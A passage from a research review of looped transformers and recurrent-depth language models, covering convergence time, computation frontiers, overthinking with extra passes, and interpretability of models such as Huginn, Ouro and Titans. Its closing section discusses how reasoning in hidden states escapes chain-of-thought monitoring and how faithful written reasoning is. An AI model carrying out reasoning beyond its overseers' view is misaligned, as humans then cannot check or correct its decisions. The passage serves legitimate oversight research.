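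In their proof for finite-state machines, Merrill and Sabharwal combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, as Liu and colleagues had done, but they use one set of weights for all input lengths instead of a different set for each length. If each layer may have its own weights, $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers are enough for $n$ symbols, so 64 symbols need at most 29 layers and 262,144 need at most 77.

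Merrill and Sabharwal then trained unlooped transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track even shuffles of five objects. The sequence length that the best networks at each depth could handle doubled with about every 4.8 extra layers, close to the four layers per doubling in the construction. This fits a method that combines pairs of shuffles, but they did not look inside the networks.

### One pass per symbol

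In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) trained looped transformers on inputs of up to about 20 symbols, setting the number of passes through the repeated block equal to the input's length. They supplied only final answers, but matching passes to length favours a block that handles one symbol per pass, because the same block must finish a nine-symbol input in nine passes and a ten-symbol input in ten. For parity, each pass could shift the input by one place and update a running bit.

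The networks remained nearly perfect on parity beyond 40 symbols. On copying and addition, they were almost perfect ten symbols beyond the training range, where ordinary transformers failed. However, the number of passes is a strong hint about the algorithm, and correct answers do not show whether the networks followed that algorithm.

### Convergence time

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, measured when each intermediate result appears. Their main networks read a series of shuffles $g_1, \dots, g_n$, with $n$ up to 32 in training, and at every position $i$ output the combined effect of the first $i$ shuffles. The convergence time of a position is the first pass after which its answer no longer changes:

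$$\tau(n,i) = \min\{k : \hat{y}_i^t = \hat{y}_i^T \text{ for all } t \geq k\}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i^t$ is the answer read from position $i$ after pass $t$, and $T$ is the last pass. Zhang and colleagues calculate the quantity above only for inputs the network solves, then examine how its largest value grows with $n$.

Suppose the input has eight shuffles. A network that adds one shuffle per pass computes the result at the last position on pass 8. If it combines pairs instead, the last position combines shuffles 7 and 8 after one pass, 5 to 8 after two, and all eight after three. A constant-depth shortcut takes the same number of passes, for example four, however many shuffles the input has.

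| Method | 8 shuffles | 16 shuffles | 32 shuffles | 64 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-depth shortcut | 4 passes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Combining in pairs | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Two shuffles per pass | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| One shuffle per pass | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

Testing a single length is not enough to identify the method, because the shortcut and the two-per-pass method both take four passes on eight shuffles. To check the measure, the researchers trained a parity network that received one new symbol per pass and therefore had to work sequentially. Its convergence time grew by exactly one pass per symbol.

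### Why skipping late passes is uninformative

Skipping a pass and checking whether the answer changes can help test whether that pass carries out a step, but only if the pass comes before the network reaches a fixed point. For example, one network might solve an input in three passes and another in eight, with both running until pass 20. If both have reached a fixed point by pass 15, skipping that pass changes neither answer, and each network's state is the same after passes 15 and 16. Neither result shows how the networks found their answers.

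Zhang and colleagues showed the problem with 64 looped transformers trained on parity or on adding one to a binary number. All were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In all 50 networks with enough solved examples, skipping one pass left every solved example correct, so this test could not distinguish the networks that generalised from those that did not.

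A measure of progress during the computation predicted accuracy on longer inputs better than path independence did. The measure is the share of a 32-symbol input that a network finished in its usual number of passes. In three groups of 16 networks, its rank correlations with accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. The path-independence score of Anil and colleagues, which compares final states, had correlations of 0.31, 0.21 and −0.66. Path independence therefore doesn't reliably predict generalisation in these networks, although it did in the earlier ones.

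### A frontier that moves as fast as training requires

The networks that learned to combine shuffles of four or five objects solved the positions in order, at a nearly constant rate. The boundary between solved and unsolved positions, which Zhang and colleagues call the computation frontier, moved at a speed that depended on how many passes the networks had in training. These are the median speeds for shuffles of four objects:

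| Passes in training for $n$ shuffles | Required positions per pass | Measured positions per pass |
|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 networks, the speed was proportional to the required rate raised to the power 0.98 ± 0.04, so doubling the required rate almost exactly doubled the speed, and the networks became just fast enough to meet it. Parity was an exception. Its frontier never moved more slowly than 1 to 1.5 positions per pass, presumably because handling several bits together is no harder than handling one. Zhang and colleagues caution that they did not show faster solutions would have been equally easy to learn.

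Another set of runs allowed only about $\log_2 n + 3$ passes, or eight for 32 shuffles. Combining the shuffles in pairs would have taken five. The networks still learned a frontier that moved about two positions per pass, too slow to reach the end of the input. Adding position codes, which a pairwise method could have used, did not change this.

Unlooped transformers seem to favour the pairwise method, as the probes of Li and colleagues suggested. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing weights across passes changes which algorithm training finds, but their direct comparison is too weak to establish this. They trained 12-layer networks with different amounts of sharing on shuffles of four objects and tested them on 64. With equal numbers of weights, the fully shared network scored 21 percent and the unshared one 15 percent. With layers of equal width, the unshared network did better, at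 26 percent. The comparison also measured only accuracy, not which algorithm each network used.

### More passes than in training

Some networks learned to combine shuffles of five objects, which have 120 possible orders, and their frontier advanced one position per pass. After eight passes on 32 shuffles, such a network should have eight positions right and a 1 in 120 chance of guessing each of the other 24 correctly, for an expected accuracy of about 26 percent. The measured averages closely match this calculation.

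| Passes | Expected from the frontier | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 13% |
| 8 | 26% | 26% |
| 16 | 50% | 51% |
| 24 | 75% | 78% |
| 32 | 100% | 99% |

If a network runs out of passes before the frontier reaches the end, extra passes should improve accuracy at the late positions. The networks trained with about $\log_2 n + 3$ passes scored 69 percent on 32 shuffles of four objects after their usual eight passes, and 97 percent after 16. Accuracy then fell to 91 percent after 24 passes and 78 percent after 48. On 64 shuffles, accuracy peaked at 66 percent, so the state deteriorated before the frontier reached the end. *Rotate the Loop* (2026) also reports that looped transformers track shuffles of five objects better with extra passes.

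When the frontier moved at speed $v$, stopping after $n/v$ passes gave nearly the best accuracy possible with any number of passes. This rule requires only measuring the speed on training lengths, without a halting gate.

On the prefix-sum benchmark, two of four looped transformers trained on strings of up to 32 bits got at least 96 percent of 128-bit strings entirely right, but none of the four solved any 256-bit strings. The convolutional networks of Bansal and colleagues solved 512-bit strings. This difference may arise because a convolution uses only neighbouring positions, whereas attention must select the right position from a number that grows with the length of the string.

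### Replacing one position's state

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the computation advances with the frontier by replacing the state of one position partway through a run and letting the network continue. Later positions that the frontier had already passed stayed correct, while those it had not yet reached became wrong. The boundary between the correct and wrong positions moved at the speed already measured from the answers. This supports the idea that the network computes each new result from the preceding ones and then stores it.

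Positions before the replaced one never changed, but this adds no evidence because information cannot flow backwards in these networks. They have no position codes, so they can detect the order of their inputs only if each position attends solely to itself and earlier positions.

One network corrected the replaced position within a pass nearly every time, while three others left the wrong result there about 95 percent of the time or more. Networks with the same kind of frontier can therefore differ in how they maintain a result.

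### The size of the multiplication table

Chaining the 60 even shuffles of five objects is in the same complexity class as chaining all 120 shuffles. In training with one pass per shuffle, however, 8 of 22 networks learned to chain the even shuffles, while no network learned to chain all 120 with the usual gradual increase in sequence length.

The obstacle already appeared with two shuffles, where the network had to learn 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations instead of 3,600. A small network failed to learn them in 40,000 training steps. When Zhang and colleagues used a larger network and trained it on pairs for longer before introducing longer series, all ten runs succeeded. The failure therefore came from the order of training and didn't show that the architecture couldn't do the task.

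Networks learned neither set of shuffles when the researchers forced them to work sequentially by revealing one shuffle per pass, although the same method had worked for parity. Retraining a successful network was much easier. In all four attempts, networks that combined even shuffles at one position per pass learned to handle two positions per pass when retrained with fewer passes.

### Following a chain of pointers

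In the shuffle task, each intermediate result is also a training target at its own position. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained networks without such intermediate targets. The networks read a shuffled list of 16 arrows, such as 3→11, 11→6 and 6→2, that together form a single cycle. They then had to name the node a given number of steps after a starting node, with 1 to 15 steps in training.

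One experiment compared a block of four layers repeated eight times with an unlooped network of 32 different layers. Both have an effective depth of 32, but the unlooped network has eight times as many weights. The table shows in how many of five runs each network learned the task for every number of steps.

| Learning rate | Looped | Unlooped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

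The unlooped network can therefore represent a solution, and the looped network's advantage is that it learns one over a wider range of settings. This advantage may not come entirely from looping, because the two networks were initialized differently. In the looped network, the output weights of each layer started at zero, so a pass initially left the state unchanged, while the unlooped network had an ordinary random start. Other researchers have found that looped transformers train erratically without the zeros, so a fairer comparison would give both networks the same start.

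Block size also mattered. At a learning rate of 0.001, blocks of two, four or eight layers, repeated to an effective depth of 32, each succeeded in at least four of five runs, while a block of 16 layers applied twice never succeeded.

On a 16-node cycle, going 15 steps forward is the same as going one step back, so no question requires more than eight steps. Sesodia and colleagues therefore also tried 32-node cycles, where going forward is always the shorter way for chains of up to 15 steps. Three looped runs learned chains of up to six, one and zero steps, and three unlooped runs learned only one step each, so the looped network's advantage on longer chains depends on a single run.

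### The staircase of intermediate nodes

Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes on the state after each layer to identify each node on the route. They counted a node as decodable if the probe's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The table gives the first layer at which each node was decodable, in one run of each network on a four-step route.

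| Network | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, learning rate 0.0003 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Unlooped, learning rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Unlooped with extra losses, learning rate 0.001 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped network, a new node appears about once per four-layer pass, so a plot of the nodes against depth looks like a staircase. In the unlooped network, all the nodes appear shortly before the end. When the loss was also measured at layers 8, 16 and 24 during training, the unlooped network produced a more uneven staircase, and two of five such runs learned the task at the higher learning rate. Looping therefore encourages a gradual solution, but an unlooped network can also learn one.

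The number of passes affected how far the model advanced in each one. A two-layer block with 16 passes usually advanced about one node per pass, while an eight-layer block with four passes advanced several. But in one run, the two-layer block answered 99 percent of eight-step questions correctly even though six of the seven intermediate nodes never became decodable. It may have stored them in a form that a linear probe can't read, or used another method.

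### Two patching tests with different results

To test whether the network uses these states, the researchers gave it two questions about the same cycle with different starting nodes. After a chosen pass, they copied the state at the answer position from one question into the other. For six-step routes, the network always gave the answer to the question the state came from if the copy was made after the second pass or later in two runs, and after the sixth or later in a third. By that point the answer depended on the copied state rather than the starting node in the question.

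The state might contain only the current node, or it might also contain information about the rest of the route. Copying the state from a run on one cycle into a run on a different cycle can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the first run has reached node 8 after two of four steps, and the second run's input contains the arrows 8→1 and 1→4. If the state contains only the current node and the network looks up the remaining arrows in its input, it should answer 4.

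This combined answer appeared more often than chance in only one of five runs, and in that run at most 19 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for guessing. The first test shows that the copied state matters, but the second gives little support for the simplest account of the algorithm. The networks may follow the route in a way that ties each state to its own cycle.

### How the two studies fit together

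Both studies found that looped transformers usually advance through the intermediate results in order, and that networks with fewer passes cover more of them per pass. The two-layer pointer network roughly matches the rule of Zhang and colleagues, since its training required up to 15 steps in 16 passes and it took about one step per pass. Probes showed that it went forwards through all 12 nodes of a 12-step route, although going back four steps would have been shorter.

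The causal evidence is stronger for the shuffles than for the pointer task. In the shuffles, each result has its own position, and replacing a state damaged only the results that the frontier account predicts. In the pointer task, all the nodes pass through one position, where older ones fade, and the most specific patching test mostly failed. Sesodia and colleagues did not test whether extra passes would let a network follow a longer chain.

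### Chains of facts stored in the weights

In these tasks, the input contains everything the network needs. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) instead studies questions that require a network to recall a chain of facts from its weights. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", for example, a network must first recall that John Lennon performed it and then that he married Yoko Ono.

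In one experiment, networks were trained on 40,000 invented facts and many two-step questions. Five percent of the facts appeared only on their own, never in a two-step question. On test questions that combined two of these facts, unlooped transformers with four or eight layers failed completely, while a four-layer block run twice learned to answer many.

Weight sharing explains the difference, because it lets a looped network use the same stored fact on any pass. An unlooped network recalls the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones, so the later layers need not store a fact that never served as a second step. In the unlooped network, the intermediate answer for these facts became readable only from about the seventh of eight layers, too late for another lookup.

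With another set of facts, Kohli and colleagues gradually lengthened the chains until a network could no longer learn them. A four-layer block with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 steps, and extra passes extended this to 24 without further training. Unlooped networks with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned longer chains than the four-layer one but did not generalise to chains longer than those they had learned. Too many passes again made the looped networks worse, and randomly varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline.

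An earlier version of the experiment had produced much more impressive results. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 steps seemed to solve chains of 80 with only 16 layer evaluations. But activation patching on a 60-step example showed that only the last few relations affected the network's answer. In that version, a relation could lead from several starting points to the same result, so after enough steps nearly all chains merged and the last few relations almost determined where they ended.

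The researchers removed this shortcut by making each relation one-to-one, so that different starting points always lead to different results. Every relation then affects the answer, as every bit does in parity. The 24-step result comes from this version.

### Why extra passes can create errors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain mathematically how extra passes can first help and then harm. Their network decides which points in a graph are connected. It starts with a matrix $P$ that spreads information one edge at a time, and each pass triples the number of steps. After $t$ passes the state is

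$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right)$$

where every entry of $E$ is the same and $\gamma$ depends on the trained weights. At $\gamma = 1$, the network spreads information correctly without limit. But if some training graphs are still unfinished after the last training pass, the loss is lowest at a slightly smaller $\gamma$, which shrinks the unfinished part.

This slight bias grows quickly. Suppose the factor in front of the bracket is 0.99 after three training passes. It is then about 0.75 after six passes and about 0.08 after eight. By that point the state is close to $E$, in which all points look equally connected, so the network predicts connections that don't exist.

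Yang and colleagues trained a network on paths of four points, using three passes. With six passes it correctly identified every connection in paths of 16 points, but it made errors with too few or too many. Training with more passes brings $\gamma$ closer to 1 and widens the range of passes that work, though it can make training harder. The network is much simpler than an ordinary transformer, since it has no softmax, and the tripling is built into its design. The theory therefore explains how overthinking can arise but does not show that the same bias causes it in the other networks.

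### Computing an answer without keeping it

Another cause, which also affected the Differentiable Neural Computer, is that training may never require the network to keep an answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained looped transformers to simulate machines with four to eight states. The input contained the machine's rules and up to 32 symbols, and the network made one pass per symbol. When the loss covered only the last position, the network was always right on 32 symbols after 32 passes, but its accuracy fell to 61 percent after one more pass and 22 percent after 64.

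Zhou and colleagues then measured the loss after the last pass at a randomly chosen position, still only one per input, so early positions had to keep their results. Accuracy after 64 passes rose to 99.8 percent.

The networks that lost their answers in later passes had still computed them correctly. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of inputs for the same machine that differed only in their first eight symbols. After pass 8, they replaced the state at position 8 in one run with the state from the other. In each of ten networks, the altered run then followed the other run exactly through the remaining 24 positions for all 237 usable pairs, when the researchers read each position on the pass that computed it. Convergence time would not detect this computation, because it counts an answer only if it lasts until the final pass.

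A position can also produce the correct answer before its state is ready for use. Zhou and colleagues froze each position as soon as its answer was correct, as a network that halts positions separately might do. This reduced accuracy at the last position from 100 to 4.1 percent in the networks trained on random positions. Freezing each position two passes later restored it to 99.8 percent. Saving the early answers outside the network while its states kept changing caused no errors.

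The maze network of Bansal and colleagues behaved similarly, although it keeps a solution once it has found one. When Zhou and colleagues froze each pixel as soon as its answer settled, the network solved none of 32 mazes. When they waited two more iterations before freezing, it solved 28, and when they waited four, it solved all 32.

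## Language models with repeated layers or a trainable memory

Since 2025, several teams have repeated layers in language models trained on ordinary text, hoping that the models would reason in their hidden states before producing each word. Extra passes through these layers raise scores on hard questions, up to a limit, but it is much less clear whether each pass carries out a step of reasoning.

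### Huginn and its random number of passes

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights but only eight layers. The first two layers, called the prelude, turn the text into vectors. The next four form a repeating block, and the last two, called the coda, predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The block starts from a random state and, as in the recall networks of Bansal and colleagues, receives the prelude's output again on every pass. With 32 passes, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

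During training, the number of passes varied at random around an average of about 32. Most values were below the average, but a few were far above it. The gradient went through only the last eight passes, which saved memory. Two earlier training runs failed. In one, the hidden state became the same for every token. In the other, the model learned not to use the state from the previous pass, so 32 passes predicted text no better than one. Rearranging the steps that rescale the state and lowering the learning rate solved both problems.

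The table shows the finished model's accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing scores 25 percent.

| Passes | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 34.9% | 57.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.1% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 34.4% | 38.2% |

When Huginn could write out its reasoning, it solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with one pass and 34.8 percent with 32 passes. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained only the question, but after about 32 when the prompt also contained 25 to 50 solved examples. The extra passes therefore seem to help the model use information in its prompt.

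Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran the block once. After training on the same amount of text, it solved 1.8 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 9.0 percent for the looped model. But the looped model ran 132 layers for each token and the single-pass model ran eight, so this comparison does not separate the benefit of looping from that of more computation.

### Ouro and its four passes

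In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the whole stack of layers instead of a block in the middle. Their Ouro models have 24 layers (1.4 billion weights) or 48 layers (2.6 billion), and the prompt enters only before the first pass. The team began training with eight passes but reduced the number to four because the loss became unstable.

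The model predicts the next token after every pass, and an exit gate learns when to stop, trained with a loss like PonderNet's. Without a correction, training favours the last pass, because later predictions are usually better and so receive more weight, which gives them more training. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues add a term that rewards spreading the exit probability over all four passes. They then freeze the model and train only the gate to continue when another pass would noticeably lower the loss.

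The next table gives scores for a fixed number of passes. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and OlympiadBench consists of competition problems. "Thinking" marks a version trained further on written reasoning.

| Passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 39.3% |

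Both models did best with the four passes used in training. The decline was probably steeper on OlympiadBench because the written solutions are long, and an error in one token can lead to errors later on.

### What an extra pass is worth

Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro matches ordinary models with two to three times as many weights. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, object that Ouro's four passes take about four times as much computation per token in training, so the model with 2.6 billion weights should be compared with one that has about 10.4 billion. The original comparison is also complicated by the training data, because Ouro trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and Qwen3, the main model it was compared with, trained on 36 trillion from a different mix.

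Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained 116 models, nearly all small, that each ran 20 layers per token. Four of these layers ran once, and the other 16 were either all different or a smaller block repeated two, four or eight times. They then fitted the loss on new text with the formula

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

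Here $N_{\text{once}}$ and $N_{\text{rec}}$ are the numbers of weights in the single-use and repeated layers, $r$ is the number of passes, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. If $\varphi$ were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one, and if it were 0, repeating a layer would add nothing. The fitted value of $\varphi$ was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

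| Repeated block | Layers run | Equivalent number of different layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 2 passes | 16 | 11.0 |
| 4 layers, 4 passes | 16 | 7.6 |
| 2 layers, 8 passes | 16 | 5.2 |

By this formula, the second pass through a four-layer block helps about as much as adding 1.5 layers, and the fourth about as much as adding 0.9, although each pass takes as much computation as four layers. A looped model with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

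The exponent also depends on the training method. It fell to 0.38 when the gradient went through only the later half of the passes, a shortcut similar to Huginn's, and rose to 0.65 when two parallel streams carried information between passes. *Parcae* (2026) studies how to spend more training computation when the number of weights is fixed, and finds that the number of passes and the amount of data should grow together. It also finds that the benefit of extra passes after training shrinks exponentially. For example, if each pass closed half of the remaining gap, five passes would close 97 percent of the original gap.

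Loss on ordinary text may understate the benefit of looping, because much of that loss depends on remembered facts. Zhu and colleagues found that small models stored about two bits of information per weight whether or not they looped. Looping helped much more when a task required combining stored knowledge. On arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, a three-layer block run four times solved 92.2 percent of the longest ones, while a model with 12 different layers solved 34.8 percent. But Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems, so it is unclear how far this advantage extends to natural language.

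Looping can also help for practical reasons. Gao and colleagues built Loopie, an openly released model with 20 billion weights that runs each layer twice before moving to the next. They report that it clearly outperformed an ordinary model with 30 billion weights trained for the same length of time. Loopie did about 1.4 times as much computation in its main layers, but storing fewer layers left memory for larger batches, which used the hardware more efficiently. The result therefore doesn't show that a repeated layer is as good as a new one.

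*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each pass of a looped model adds delay when generating text, and that a standard implementation stores separate attention data for each pass. Zhu and colleagues cut this storage to a quarter by keeping only the last pass's data while Ouro generated its answer. Ouro's GSM8K score fell only from 78.92 to 78.85 percent. Keeping only the first pass's data cut the score to 18.73 percent, so later tokens depend heavily on what the later passes computed.

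### Looking for a chain of reasoning in Huginn

If Huginn reasons step by step, its intermediate results should appear in order over successive passes. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues looked for this order in short arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. They told the model to give only the answer and ran it for 16 passes. They read its intermediate states with either the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly, or a "coda lens", which first runs the state through the coda.

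Lu and colleagues analysed 67 problems that Huginn had solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If Huginn followed a chain of reasoning, the intermediate result (6 in the example) would become a likely output before the final answer (7). Instead, both rose quickly among the likely outputs during the first few passes, with the final answer generally ahead. In most problems, the two swapped places at around the sixth pass. Lu and colleagues left the swap for later work to explain.

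The two lenses often disagreed. After the block's fourth layer, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". A result that seems missing may therefore be present in a form the chosen lens can't decode. The problems were also simple enough that the model might have done both operations within one pass, in which case comparing passes would not reveal their order. Lu and colleagues accept that their tests do not rule out a hidden chain, and they did not alter any states.

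Their other test is more informative about how much written reasoning the repeated passes can replace. Without written reasoning, Huginn's GSM8K score rose from 3.1 percent with four passes to 4.9 percent with 32, and was no higher with 256. With written reasoning, it was 24.9 percent, so the extra passes did not make up for the missing written steps.

### A forward pass repeated

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared what each layer does on different passes. They studied Huginn, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, a Parcae model and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to loop its middle layers. On 256 GSM8K problems, the state settled in every model except Ouro, whose state was still drifting after many more passes than it was trained with.

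A settled model still changes its state within each pass. If a four-layer block ends every pass in the same state, each layer receives the same input and produces the same output as in the previous pass, so the state repeats the same cycle of four points.

Ordinary transformers tend to work in stages. Some layers, often early ones, mix information between tokens, middle layers build a representation of the content, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues measured how evenly each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens as an indicator of mixing, trained linear probes to answer multiple-choice questions from the hidden states, and applied the logit lens. In Ouro, each pass went through much the same stages as a complete Llama model. In later passes, the early layers moved the hidden state away from a next-token prediction, and the late layers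 then restored the prediction.

This looks more like repeated revision of a whole prediction than a series of different reasoning steps. The evidence is indirect, though, because an attention pattern can stay the same while the content it moves changes, so two passes with identical mixing scores could still carry out different steps of a calculation. The settled cycle also doesn't show how a model reached its answer, because late passes look alike once the state has settled, as Zhang and colleagues proved for looped networks in general.

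Huginn fits the pattern less well. Its mixing profile did not resemble any ordinary model's. Probe accuracy rose over about ten passes before levelling off, so its early passes seem to build up information gradually.

Blayney and colleagues also tested whether settling explains why some models tolerate extra passes. They trained small Parcae-style models with at most 16 passes, using a single number, $\rho$, to set how much of the old state carried over to the next pass. At $\rho = 0.25$, predictions stayed equally good up to 128 passes. At $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 passes. This supports the idea that Ouro's drift contributes to its decline after four passes, though Ouro also differs from the stable models in that it was trained with a fixed maximum of four.

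### When the model decides on a token

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, applied the same measurements to eight models from four families. For each token of an answer, they found the first pass after which the model's top prediction no longer changed. In the Ouro models, Parcae and a looped version of the language model OLMo, the prediction was final after the first pass for 76 to 89 percent of tokens. In LoopUS, it was final after two passes for 96 percent. Only Huginn's predictions settled gradually, with 33 percent final after the first pass and 90 percent after 8 to 11.

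The models did not change their choices noticeably more often on harder mathematics problems. The exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the average number of changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

Most tokens are easy to predict, so these averages can hide the few that matter. If the first pass settles 80 percent of a 300-token solution, the later passes still change the other 60 tokens, and one of these may be a crucial number. Ouro scores poorly on OlympiadBench with a single pass, which shows how much such changes can matter.

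Later passes may also retrieve information. When a text stated the answer to a question, the smaller Ouro model's attention to that part was low at first. Within two more passes, it increased 16-fold, to about twice what it would be if attention were spread evenly.

Results also depended on the model and the method in other decoding work from 2026. Olszowiec and colleagues report that Wang and Reid could decode Ouro's states directly. They add that a more elaborate lens, based on how small changes in a state affect the output, failed at the boundaries between Ouro's passes and worked over only about two passes in Huginn. They also cite Luo and Yu's finding that a pass can agree with the final answer without being correct.

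Sesodia and colleagues point out that natural text, unlike their pointer task, has no known correct intermediate states. A word problem may have several valid solutions with different intermediate quantities. If a lens finds none of these quantities, the model may have solved the problem another way, stored the result in another form, or recalled the answer.

### Titans: a memory made of weights

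Other language models extend the line of work on memory. In *Titans* (2024), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni replace the table of rows with a small neural network $M$, whose weights change while the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and measures how badly the memory recalls the value from the key:

$$\ell_t = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

It then takes a step of gradient descent on the memory's weights:

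$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell_t, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ sets the size of the step, $\eta_t$ carries over part of the previous change, and $\alpha_t$ makes old contents fade. Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 0.8. With $\theta_t = 0.25$ and the other two settings at zero, the weight rises to 0.4. If the same pair appears again, the error is smaller, so the weight rises by only 0.2, to 0.6. The memory therefore changes most when the input is unexpected. The model reads from the memory by running $M$ on a query without changing the weights.

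A Neural Turing Machine writes to particular rows of its memory, so researchers can follow its weightings over those rows and replace a single stored vector. In Titans, one write can change every weight of the memory, and the same weights hold many associations. Because no row corresponds to one item, it is harder to infer the model's algorithm from how it uses its memory.

Behrouz and colleagues argue that Titans can in theory track states that a fixed-depth transformer cannot. Their experiments included language modelling, DNA sequences and BABILong, which hides facts like those in bAbI stories inside very long texts. BABILong tests whether a model can find and combine distant facts, but it doesn't show that the memory supports a general procedure such as copying or sorting.

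### Hidden and written reasoning

People and monitoring software can read the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Olszowiec and colleagues note that this kind of monitoring does not work at all for reasoning in hidden states. Even written reasoning does not always reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Zhu and colleagues argue that looping could make reasoning more faithful, meaning that the intermediate steps determine the answer. They tested Ouro on whether pairs of questions meant the same thing and read its answer after each pass. The answers after the second and fourth passes matched on only 361 of 1,000 pairs. Probes on the state before a pass also could not reliably predict the answer after it. In an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning, by contrast, a probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly, which they took as a sign that the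 written reasoning hardly affected the answer.

These results show that later passes can change Ouro's answer, but not that they do so by reasoning. Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers, each evenly split, would agree about half the time. The observed agreement was only 36 percent, which suggests that one pass favoured "yes" and the other "no". A simple bias could explain this. Zhu and colleagues write that they could not manipulate the hidden reasoning, so they relied on observation. Researchers have since replaced hidden states in smaller looped transformers. Doing the same in Ouro would show whether a particular intermediate state determines the answer.

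They also suggest running safety checks on the tokens predicted by an early pass before the user sees any output. Such checks could catch a harmful answer, but they wouldn't show why the model was about to write it. For now, the models' reasoning is only partly hidden, because Huginn needs written steps for most of the GSM8K problems it can solve, and the Ouro Thinking models were trained to write out their reasoning. The problem would become more serious if extra passes began to replace those written steps.
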